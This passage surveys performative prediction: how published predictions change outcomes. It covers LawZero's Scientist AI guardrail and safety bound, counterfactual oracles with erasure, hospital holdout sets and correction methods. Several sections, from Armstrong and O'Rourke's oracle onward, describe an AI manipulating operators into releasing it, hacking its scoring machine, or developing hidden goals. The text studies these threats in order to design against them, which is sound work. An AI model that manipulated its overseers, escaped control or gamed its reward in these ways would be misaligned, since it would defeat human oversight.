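asks how probable y is if the system releases the answer q. The "do" term marks an intervention, as it did for the hospital scores. Training pushes the reply towards the posterior's reply to the same query, and no signal flows back from the imagined release. The network can therefore learn that announcing a high risk leads to treatment without gaining anything from the treatment.

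In the hospital ward example, if staff treat a share of the flagged patients equal to the predicted risk, the correct prediction is 0.6 − 0.3p when the system releases a score of p, and 60% when it releases nothing. One predictor can give both answers, whereas a hospital that simply retrains its score ends up with 46% and loses the 60% baseline.

The system still has to release a single number. Bengio and colleagues ask for a self-consistent prediction, so it would release 46%. If staff instead treat the group only when the score is above 50%, no self-consistent prediction exists, and the system would release the number with the smallest error. That number is 50%, and 60% of the group would then deteriorate. The 2025 proposal had suggested predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else, which would give the 60% baseline. A nurse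 deciding whom to treat would want the baseline, while a manager planning next month's beds would want the 46%, so the better choice seems to depend on who uses the prediction.

Sometimes several predictions are self-consistent. If voters trusted the system enough to elect whichever candidate it named, either name would come true. The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, must then choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule that prefers the answer with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits least about the future. Either way, the predictor has no stake in the election, but a rule that somebody wrote may still decide it. The design is still a real improvement because it moves this influence to a place where people can examine it.

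### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the same predictor to estimate the risk of doing so. The designers first name a harmful event H. The guardrail then calculates

logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = noprediction))

where c is the context of the request, "noprediction" means staying silent, and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A negative difference counts as zero. If the difference reaches a threshold α, the system withholds its answer.

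In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm were 1% when the figure is withheld (a number added here for the arithmetic), releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. A rise from 1% to 2% would add only 0.7. The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account. LawZero considers this acceptable because people choose the threshold openly, while the underlying network has no preference about the outcome.

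This rule assumes that withholding an output is safe, but in the ward, 24 of the flagged patients would deteriorate without a score, instead of 12. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis. Many small increases in risk could also add up, even if each stays below α. The safety argument therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole sequence of releases, and assumes that the ideal posterior behind its guardrail would stay within that threshold.

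### The safety bound

No real training run will reach the posterior exactly. The worry is that an imperfect predictor might underestimate harm in just the pattern that lets a harmful plan through, either by accident or because the network has developed a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

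A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with permanent silence. The test uses probabilities from the posterior P_n.

Both factors are defined using loss bands, which group all possible predictors so that those in each band have about the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest amount by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band. The following numbers are invented.

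| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Training multiplies this by | Dangerous after training | Runs now in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 per billion | 5 | 20 per billion | 10% |
| Middle | 1 per billion | 50 | 50 per billion | 20% |
| Low | 2 per billion | 10 | 20 per billion | 70% |

R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 per billion, or one in five million. The actual probability in this example is 26 per billion. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst multiplier from another. But if C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

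Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality in a few lines by averaging over the bands. They assume that a finite C_bad exists. They argue that both factors are small, and the safety of the system depends on this.

They argue that, for R_shell, serious harm takes coordination. They imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns in the conversations of each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They call this figure only illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. Still, the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes independence. A network with one mistaken general belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Their requirement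 that training give real weight to questions about harm would help, because such a belief would then raise the loss. But they acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. This makes a large C_bad less likely but still possible, since training could favour dangerous predictors through an accidental correlation, for instance if they happened to have features that the optimiser favours for other reasons. In practice, researchers can't compute either factor directly. They could search a loss band for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it.

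A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches P_n, so if P_n is safe with its guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. But this holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out unsafe behavior from a partly trained network.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long pointed out that it is easy to turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Bengio accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that he wants to build an agent in much this way. He worries that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn where the guardrail makes mistakes. He proposes training both as one network and keeping the agent away from cases where the guardrail is uncertain. He said the same mathematics would cover this agent, but the July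 2026 paper excludes agents built on the predictor, so the published bound does not apply to them.

Another objection is that a system confined to old data will understand less. Records in which two things occur together do not show which caused the other, and experiments are the usual way to find out. Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of this objection. If two theories explain all the past data equally well, their system averages over them and does not look for an experiment that would distinguish them. Bengio replied in the interview that the data can include other people's experiments and the recorded actions of other agents. A good predictor can also calculate how much a proposed experiment would teach, and a separate system with a guardrail could then run it. This seems a fair answer for science in general. The drawback is that the experiment's results can change the predictor's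 parameters only through further training.

The network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Because the Scientist AI expresses its intermediate reasoning in ordinary sentences and assigns each one a probability, people can question it about anything it can put into words. Bengio and colleagues say that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what the network represents may have no equivalent in language.

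Bengio expects the method to cost about as much as ordinary training, because it can use the same architectures and raw text. Using the system to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the computing cost if the monitor had to be as capable as the agent, though he thinks a specialised one could be smaller. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be far cheaper than training from scratch, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview, and Bengio expected talks with governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon. He thought that would be enough for a proof of concept, though tiny compared with what the leading AI companies have.

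The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Bengio described plans to train models of less than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to fine-tune larger ones, to test whether they become more honest without losing capability. The July 2026 paper reports no such experiment. It lists tests of contextualization, the system's caution and its grasp of language as future work. One proposed test is whether the system distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in fields where its training data is mostly in the second form.

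### What the dataset has to contain

Every guarantee in the design is relative to P_n, and therefore to the records in D_n. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset holds enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. This is probably the most serious gap, because P_n is both the training target and the standard for judging which predictors are dangerous. If nothing in the records suggests that a new compound is toxic, a perfect predictor may allow a recipe for it and still count as safe under the theorem. The posterior should reflect uncertainty about unfamiliar compounds, which should make the guardrail stricter. But it can reflect only possibilities to which the prior and data give some weight.

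The guardrail compares what would happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it withheld it, but a dataset collected before the system existed contains no examples of people reacting to its answers. The predictor has to infer those reactions from how people responded to other forecasts and advisers. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Data on the system's own influence would then have to come from deliberate experiments.

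## The case for producing untouched data by hiding some outputs

Records that predate a system get older every year, and nobody can collect more of them. But the people who run the system can create new untouched records while it is in use by hiding a small, random share of its outputs and waiting to see what happens. Nobody can act on a hidden output, so these cases should show today's baseline outcome.

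In AI systems that answer questions, erasure means hiding a prediction from everyone until its outcome is known, and training only on cases where the prediction was hidden. Hospitals and websites can do this with a randomly chosen holdout.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed erasure for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still do harm, because its answers can persuade people to act. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer.

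An oracle's operators could switch it off before anyone reads its answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to be accurate. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with a random draw. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading its answer. Occasionally the draw selects an erasure, and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was.

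Let F be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

The best answer follows in two steps. Since the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the expected reward is

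P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E)

where the E before a bracket means "expected value" and the E inside a bracket is the erasure. The operators set P(E), so the oracle can only improve the other factor. With squared error, that factor equals

−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

In an erased case nobody reads o, so o affects neither the variance of F nor its expected value. The oracle can therefore reduce only the last term, which reaches zero when o = E(F | E). Its best answer is the value F is expected to have when nobody reads the answer. A message that persuades people to release the oracle does not increase the oracle's reward, because they read the message only after the reward has been set to zero.

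The design works only for questions whose outcome a machine can check. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, a doctor still has to give the treatment when the answer is erased, or there will be nothing to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread answers are scored. One erasure can cover many questions, with their scores added together.

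### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a question whose outcome depends on the answer. A small neural network had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned

profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast

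For a company with a baseline of 6, a public forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A network that learned from public cases would raise its forecast to 7.8, which would produce a profit of 8.88, and so on until the forecast reached 10.5, which is self-consistent because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would then match the profit exactly, but both would be 75% above the baseline.

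The counterfactual oracle learned only from erased cases. Its error in those cases fell to zero, so it had learned the baseline. Its error in public cases did not fall to zero, because its forecasts influenced profits. For example, it forecast 6 and the company then earned 7.8. If each company comes up equally often, the rule implies that the average squared error in public cases should settle at about 19. More training on erased cases would not reduce this error, which matters to an investor who reads "6" as a prediction of what the company will earn.

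The experiment confirms what this kind of training aims at, but it provides little evidence about safety because the network had only 26 numbers to learn and no way to manipulate anyone.

It also leaves out the drawbacks of erasure, because its results graph counts only the erased cases. Collecting 1,000 training cases takes 100,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1% and 10,000 at 10%. Either way, 1,000 people get no answer. A higher rate provides the data sooner but makes each user less likely to get an answer. The operators also have to wait for each outcome, which takes three months if the system is predicting a share price three months ahead.

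### Ordinary learning on cases chosen at random

Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle is a fairly ordinary method under another name. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with the right answer. "Online" means that it keeps learning while in use. The system's own output must not influence the right answers, and hiding the output ensures that it doesn't.

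Random selection gives this method an advantage over a fixed dataset. Questions put to a system today may differ from those in a five-year-old dataset, and the system may handle them badly. With erasure, any of today's questions could become a training case, and the draw takes place after the system has answered. Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed a similar scheme, as arguing that if the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases where people use it, so good behaviour in training should mean good behaviour in use. This argument covers the questions and the system's answers, but not what happens after people read an answer, because no training case includes that.

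Online learning also lets the system adjust to drift, but Dai warns that a system built with the machine learning of the time might perform very badly, and possibly in a malign way, while adjusting.

He considers it wrong or misleading to call the design safe, and lists several remaining dangers. The oracle might predict that an unfriendly government or a hostile AI will one day control its training signal, and give answers that suit that controller. Similarly, it might infer that the world is probably a simulation, and give answers that suit whoever is running it. If it cannot predict human behaviour exactly, it might rely on an approximate model of a human, which could have inhuman values. Finally, training might produce a network that pursues something other than a low error on the present question, a problem researchers call inner alignment.

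The comments on the post focus on inner alignment. Dai had written that cheating is impossible if a secure machine simply measures the distance between the answer and the outcome. Alex Turner objected that this machine is a physical device in the same world as the oracle, so the scheme depends on making it very hard to hack. Christiano replied that gradient descent does not push a network towards hacking it, and that the real issue is what kind of network training produces. Dai pointed out that a network that tries to be accurate and a network that tries to get a good reading from the machine behave identically until there is a chance to cheat, and that even the first might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Training would need to produce a network that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it has over the outcome, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".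 He added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind.

Evan Hubinger raised the related possibility that the network might optimize for its score on later questions even if nothing in training rewarded this, because networks that do so might be simpler. Dai doubted this would happen with gradient descent, which he expected to keep adjusting the network until it stopped doing so. Neither had experiments that could settle the question.

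### Erasure without a reward

Christiano had also asked whether the oracle needs a reward function at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers that it does not. The oracle can be a program that predicts the next item in a sequence. Its input is a history h of past observations and predictions. In an erased case, a special marker e follows the history. The program always predicts what comes after h and e, whether or not an erasure happens.

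This works if the hidden prediction really has no effect. For any next observation x and any two predictions p and p′, the set-up must satisfy

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

Armstrong points out that the counterfactual prediction is easier to interpret than an ordinary one because its definition doesn't depend on the effects of publishing it. A program that predicts the effects of its own published output has to find a prediction that stays accurate once it is published, and people may have little idea what that will be.

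Comparing the two also shows how much room there is for manipulation. For the company with a baseline of 6, the program would predict 6 if told to assume an erasure and 10.5 if not. The gap of 4.5 indicates that publishing a forecast will move the result. To learn the higher number, the program would presumably need some cases where people read its forecasts, so this check requires contaminated records as well as untouched ones.

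### How influence gets back into hidden cases

Hiding an answer protects the record only if nothing else reveals or replaces it. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for the company above, and an investor asks a second oracle the same question. The second oracle predicts 6, the investor acts on it, and the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle's hidden case records 7.8 instead of 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a hidden question again. If an oracle predicts that people will ask again, it will forecast what happens when its own answer is hidden and another oracle's is visible, instead of what happens when people see no answer at all.

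The same thing can happen even when nobody breaks a rule. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle, for instance to predict the stock market, without coordinating when they hide the answers. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers usually aren't, so each oracle learns from data the others have influenced.

Using the numbers from the company experiment, suppose two firms each hide 1% of their oracle's forecasts at random, and when only one forecast is public, it moves profits by the rule above. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, the second's is almost always public, so the first learns to predict 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's forecast. The second learns from the first in the same way. Both forecasts rise to about 10.4, almost as high as the self-consistent forecast, although neither oracle has trained on a case in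 which people saw its own forecast.

The commenter suggested that the groups share a source of random numbers so that they all hide the same cases. This would work, but rival firms would have to agree to it. A firm acting alone could train only on cases where both forecasts happened to be hidden. If each forecast is hidden 1% of the time, that is one question in 10,000, so collecting 1,000 training cases would take ten million questions.

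Hiding an answer does not remove the effects of earlier answers. If last year's forecast persuaded investors to pay for a new factory, this year's profit includes the factory's earnings even when this year's forecast is hidden. Armstrong's condition permits this, because the history h contains the earlier predictions. A hidden case shows what happens when nobody reads the present answer, which can differ a good deal from what would have happened if the oracle had never existed.

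### Holding out patients

A hospital faces a simpler version of the problem, because nobody expects a risk score to try to escape human control. It only needs records of care that the score did not influence. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) work out how a health service could produce these records and how many patients it would need. Their main example is ASPRE, a score that uses measurements from early pregnancy to estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers that risk but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors want to give it only to the women who need it most.

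Nobody calculates the score for women in the holdout, so their doctors decide about aspirin without it. The health service then fits the next version of the score to these women's records alone. It chooses these women towards the end of the current version's period of use, so that their records are recent when the next version takes over.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that untreated patients whose doctors saw a score are not an adequate substitute for patients whose scores were hidden. The doctors presumably had reasons for not treating them, so these patients are likely to differ from others with the same score.

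They compare the holdout with two easier policies: keeping the old score and refitting it on everyone's contaminated records. They assume that the true risk drifts gradually and unpredictably, that harm rises with the squared error of the score, and that nobody has usable records of which treatments the score prompted. Without such records the baseline is not identifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind would not settle its value. Under these assumptions, the avoidable harm from either easier policy grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout of the right size, the avoidable harm approaches what it would be if the health service could observe baseline outcomes without depriving anyone of a score. If there is no drift, keeping the old score is better than holding anyone out.

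This argument is strong where its assumptions hold, but the assumption about treatment records seems the most open to challenge. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend that assumption by saying that medical decisions are so complicated that even a full record of treatments would not show which ones were due to the score.

### How many to hold out

A larger holdout produces a better score, but more people go without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

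ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the number of patients and n the number held out. k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, for instance the chance of pre-eclampsia. k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n held-out records, and it falls more and more slowly as n grows. The total is lowest when

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n)(N − n)

The left side is what one more patient loses by joining the holdout, and the right side is what everyone else gains from the slightly better score.

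If the excess loss from an imperfect score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the holdout, the best n grows with the square root of the population size N. A population four times as large then needs a holdout twice as large, so each patient's chance of being in it is halved.

The ASPRE example assumes a region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so N is about 400,000. The best holdout size is 12,684 pregnancies, or about 3% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. A woman in the holdout would have a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for a woman with a score, which means roughly 40 additional cases in the holdout. The expected total over the five years is 8,177 cases, compared with about 9,400 if all 400,000 pregnancies had the higher risk.

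These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to the right number for a real clinic. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more records. A second method of calculation gave a holdout of 13,313. They recommend around 12,000 in the text and around 10,000 in the abstract. The exact number matters little, because the total cost hardly changes near the minimum. In an earlier version of the paper, they advise erring toward a holdout that is too large, since the cost can rise much faster when it is too small.

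They also urge hospitals to plan the holdout before putting a score into use. The team that rebuilt Scotland's SPARRA score had no such plan, which is partly why they resorted to showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores.

### Who goes without

The main objection to the holdout is that 40 women would develop pre-eclampsia because they were in it. In an ordinary medical trial, doctors can randomise patients with a fairly clear conscience because they do not yet know which treatment is better. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* points out that this defence does not apply to a holdout, because doctors should use the score only if it works, and if it works, they know that the held-out patients are worse off.

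Asking for consent does not solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a score fitted to their records may be wrong for everyone else. A health service may also not find enough volunteers. A representative holdout therefore has to include people who did not agree to it. They can still have any treatment their doctor would offer without a score, but a patient who knew that a score existed might reasonably expect to be scored.

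The argument for hiding some outputs is that every alternative also harms somebody. An outdated or contaminated score misleads doctors about all their patients, whereas a holdout limits the harm to the few patients whose scores are hidden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues even say that not using a holdout can be unethical.

The strength of this argument depends on what the score is for. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* compares SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis and alerts staff. A general practitioner without a SPARRA score has plenty of other information about the patient and usually months to act, whereas a sepsis patient without an alert may die within hours. The paper considers a holdout defensible for SPARRA but a gross violation of research ethics for the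 sepsis model, with or without consent. In the cost formula, k₁ becomes infinite if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

The hospitals that most need untouched records often cannot ethically create them by hiding scores, because where a missing score would do the most harm, a wrong score would usually do a lot of harm too.

Health services can reduce the unfairness by withholding a score only while they introduce it. The same paper cites a stepped-wedge trial in Wales of a score for emergency admissions. In this design, places start using the score at different times, in random order, and those still waiting provide the comparison. Every place eventually gets the score, but no new untouched records are then produced for later updates.

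### Doctors who remember the score

A holdout also works only if the score does not affect the care of people who do not get one. A doctor who has seen thousands of scores may learn which patients tend to get high ones. In the ward from the earlier example, 24 of the 40 high-risk patients deteriorate if the staff have never had a score. Suppose the staff have learned to recognise half of those 24 without a score, and treatment again works half the time. Then 18 deteriorate, and the group's measured risk in the holdout is 45% instead of 60%.

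Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem because, if the doctors' new habits last, those habits are now part of ordinary care and the change counts as drift. That answer is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know what would happen if it withheld the score tomorrow. It is less satisfactory if the hospital wants to know what the score has achieved, or if the habits fade once the scores are gone.

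If the habits do not last, hospitals can assign some doctors to treat only held-out patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* describes a version in which whole hospitals or districts go without the score. Every patient in a district then gets the same standard of care, and no doctor has to ignore the score for one patient while using it for the next. But care then depends on where people live, and a few unusual districts could make the records unrepresentative.

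### Effects that outlast the experiment

Withholding an output is ethically much easier when the output is a recommendation or an advertisement, and companies can randomise on a large scale. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment on a video app in which users were randomly assigned to be eligible or ineligible to see a reminder video. Some eligible users never saw it, so comparing the two groups directly would understate its effect on those who did. The analysis corrects for this. If half the eligible group saw the video, for example, and the group's average use fell by one minute a day, the effect on those who saw it would be a fall of two minutes. The researchers kept tracking overall and night-time use of the app after the experimental week ended.

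This is a holdout for a single video, and the recommender still chose the rest of what people saw. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) likewise compares one recommender with another. For one week, each user received a single recommended show. The control group got the show they were most likely to play, and another group got the show with the highest estimated long-term value. Over 60 days, the median listening time was more than 80% higher in the long-term group. Because both groups received recommendations, the experiment does not measure what people would have listened to without any. It does show why the length of the follow-up matters, since the two recommenders mostly chose different shows and a test that counted only the first play would have favoured the control group's method by design.

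Even a long follow-up can mislead if the people in the experiment are not the people who will use the service later. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains how this happens when some kinds of user leave sooner than others. In an invented example, a new service has 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 casual users, and 100 more of each join every month.

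| | Current algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who leave each month | 2% | 2.5% |
| Casual users who leave each month | 50% | 40% |
| Of the first 2,000 users, left after one month | 1,480 | 1,575 |
| Total users in the long run | 5,200 | 4,250 |

The new algorithm does better in a one-month test because it keeps more casual users. In the long run, the service loses nearly a fifth of its users by adopting it, because heavy users stay for years and the slight increase in how many of them leave adds up.

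A short holdout in a hospital has the same weakness. Withholding a score from patients for three months shows what happens to them in those months, but their health at the start already reflects years of care that the score helped to direct. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say they do not model such long-term effects. Withholding the score from the same people for ten years would capture more of these effects, but the whole burden would fall on those people, and the holdout would be much harder to justify. If everyone must receive an output, the remaining options are to add a little random noise to every output or to try to recover the baseline from contaminated records.

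## The case for recovering the baseline from contaminated records

Hospitals, banks and websites already hold large archives of contaminated records, and in most cases nobody hid any outputs while the records were accumulating. Those who favour correction think these archives can still be useful. If an analyst can work out how much a system's outputs changed the outcomes, she can remove that effect to recover the baseline. A hospital that knew its risk score had lowered patients' chance of deterioration by ten percentage points could add ten points to the recorded rate, but it is hard to find out how large the effect was.

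### Why more records may not help

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang, explains the main obstacle. Let X be what the system knows about a person, Ŷ its prediction and Y the outcome. Suppose that, apart from random variation,

Y = g(X) + αŶ

Here g(X) is the part of the outcome that depends on the person, and α is the change in the outcome when the prediction rises by one unit. The analyst has records of X, Ŷ and Y and wants to find g and α.

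Most deployed models always give the same prediction for the same inputs, so Ŷ = f(X) for some fixed function f. The analyst can then pick any other number α′ and define

g′(X) = g(X) + (α − α′) f(X)

Adding α′f(X) to this gives g(X) + αf(X) again, so g′ and α′ fit every record exactly as well as g and α do. For example, let X be a patient's risk without any score, and suppose the score reports that risk correctly. Patients with a score of 60% deteriorate 42% of the time, and the recorded rate is always 0.7 times the score. At least three explanations fit:

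| Explanation | g(X) | α | Risk at a score of 60%, with the score's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score prevents harm | X | −0.3 | 60% |
| The score has no effect | 0.7X | 0 | 42% |
| The score causes harm | 0.2X | 0.5 | 12% |

No number of such records would help the analyst choose between them, because patients with the same X always received the same score. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and it makes the baseline non-identifiable.

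An analyst who ignores the problem and gives a learning algorithm the prediction as an extra input may do worse than if she had left the prediction out. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang simulated an effect of this kind in census data on income and fitted a model to 200,000 records. The fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. It worked until a different system supplied the predictions, and then the fitted model's errors were larger than those of a model that had never used the predictions.

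Leaving the prediction out also increases error under a new system. With squared error, the additional loss is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. This loss is small if the new system closely resembles the old one, but a hospital that wants to know what would happen without any score is asking about a large change.

### When the records do settle the question

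Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three situations in which an analyst can separate the effect of the prediction from everything else.

One way to recover the baseline is to use randomness in the predictions. If people with the same X received different predictions by chance, the analyst can compare their outcomes directly. The old system must have had some chance of giving each person the prediction whose effect she wants to learn. Some organisations create such randomness by adding noise to the numbers they publish, so that nobody can work out an individual's data. If the noise can take any value, the analyst can in principle learn the effect of any prediction, but if it never exceeds five points, she can learn only about predictions within five points of the ones the system would have given without it. A lender could produce ideal data by assigning interest rates at random, but regulation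 is an obstacle.

Randomness can also arise by accident. A test measures a student's ability imperfectly, so two equally able students may get different predictions of how they will do at college. An analyst who knows enough about the measurement errors can use this randomness.

The effect can also be identified when the deployed model is overparameterized, meaning here that it is more complicated than the real relationship between X and the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5Ŷ and the deployed model predicts x + x². The recorded outcomes then follow 2.5x + 0.5x². If the analyst knows that g is a straight line, the x² term can only have come from the prediction, so α must be 0.5 and g must be 2x. If the deployed model had predicted a multiple of x instead, she could not have separated g from the effect of the prediction.

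This argument requires the effects of X and Ŷ to add together, and the analyst must know in advance how complicated g can be. If g were 2.5x + 0.5x² and the prediction had no effect, the records would look the same, and she would wrongly conclude that α was 0.5. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang expect the condition to hold often, since modern models are usually very flexible. But a flexible model may still learn a simple pattern. If retraining has reached the point where predictions match the average recorded outcomes, then f = g + αf, so f = g / (1 − α). The prediction is then a multiple of g, and this way of finding α fails because it requires the deployed model's errors to be more complicated than g.

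In the remaining situation, the system gives only a few outputs, such as "flagged" and "not flagged". Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose underlying risk is above 50%. Patients at 49% and 51% are almost alike, but only those at 51% are flagged. If about half of the patients just below the line deteriorate and only a quarter of those just above it do, the flag seems to have prevented deterioration in about a quarter of patients near the line. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It requires X to vary continuously and the outcome to change smoothly with X except at the line.

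To apply the result to patients far from the line, the analyst must again assume that the effects add together. If treatment instead halves the risk of everyone flagged, a patient with a baseline risk of 80% has a recorded risk of 40%. An analyst who adds back the 25 points she measured at the line will get 65% rather than 80%. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang acknowledge that without the assumption, the method is reliable only for patients near the line.

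The paper tests all three situations on the census data. In each one, a model that used the old predictions as an input did about as well under a new system as a model trained on that system's own data. A small amount of noise was enough, and so was a moderate number of records. These results confirm the mathematics, but the experiments simulated the effects in a form that met its assumptions. Even then, errors grew when the new system's predictions differed greatly from the old ones. The paper therefore recommends changing a deployed model gradually and learning from each step, but correcting back to the baseline is usually a much larger step.

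### Keeping a log

All of these methods require a record of the predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that standard research datasets rarely include them. If the old program and all its inputs survive, a hospital may be able to recalculate the scores. But where doctors have to look a score up, as with SPARRA in Scotland, it would also help to know whether they looked at it.

A log of this kind weakens an argument for holdouts from the previous section. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed that nobody could tell which treatments a score had prompted, and concluded that the baseline was not identifiable. An analyst who treats the score itself as the cause can study how outcomes change with it, without tracing individual treatments or observing the doctors' reasoning. But she still needs one of the three situations above, and a log of a deterministic score may not provide one.

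In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) address the baseline more directly. They treat the introduction of a decision support system as a shift between two domains, and derive conditions under which analysts can transfer knowledge of average outcomes from one domain to the other. Where the conditions hold, a hospital can retrain its model to estimate the risk patients would face without the system.

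### Adding a little noise

A company that runs its own system can add the randomness itself. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, 2013) developed a way to do this for a search engine, where many programs use one another's outputs and nobody can list every way a prediction might affect the data.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example in which a team builds a program that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, using the expected price of a click on an advertisement as one input. Another team hears about the program and starts looking for more advertisements whenever the estimate is high. Both teams have acted reasonably, but more advertisers now compete for the query, the price of a click rises, and the higher price raises the program's estimate further.

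Let ŷ be the program's prediction in the current period. Wager and colleagues write ŷ[∅] for the prediction it would make in the next period if it had never published any predictions, and ŷ[ŷ] for the one it makes after publishing ŷ. Feedback is the difference:

feedback = ŷ[ŷ] − ŷ[∅]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same query. Turning the program off occasionally would reveal ŷ[∅], but other software depends on its predictions, and it may be unclear what that software should do without one. The method therefore keeps the program running and publishes ŷ + ν, where ν (nu) is a small random number that is recorded. Since ν is independent of everything else, it can be related to the next period's prediction only if publishing a prediction affects later ones. If the effect is proportional to the published prediction, a simple regression measures its size.

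The same regression works when the analyst is interested in an outcome Y:

estimate of α = Cov(Y, ν) / Var(ν)

The covariance in the numerator measures how far the outcome and the noise move together. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is roughly

spread of Y / (spread of ν × √n)

where n is the number of records and "spread" means standard deviation. If the outcome has a spread of 1 and the noise a spread of 0.05, the standard error is 1 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.2 with 10,000 records and 0.02 with a million. If α is really −0.3, the smaller dataset will often fail to distinguish it from zero, while the larger one will usually put it between −0.34 and −0.26. Halving the noise would require four times as many records for the same precision.

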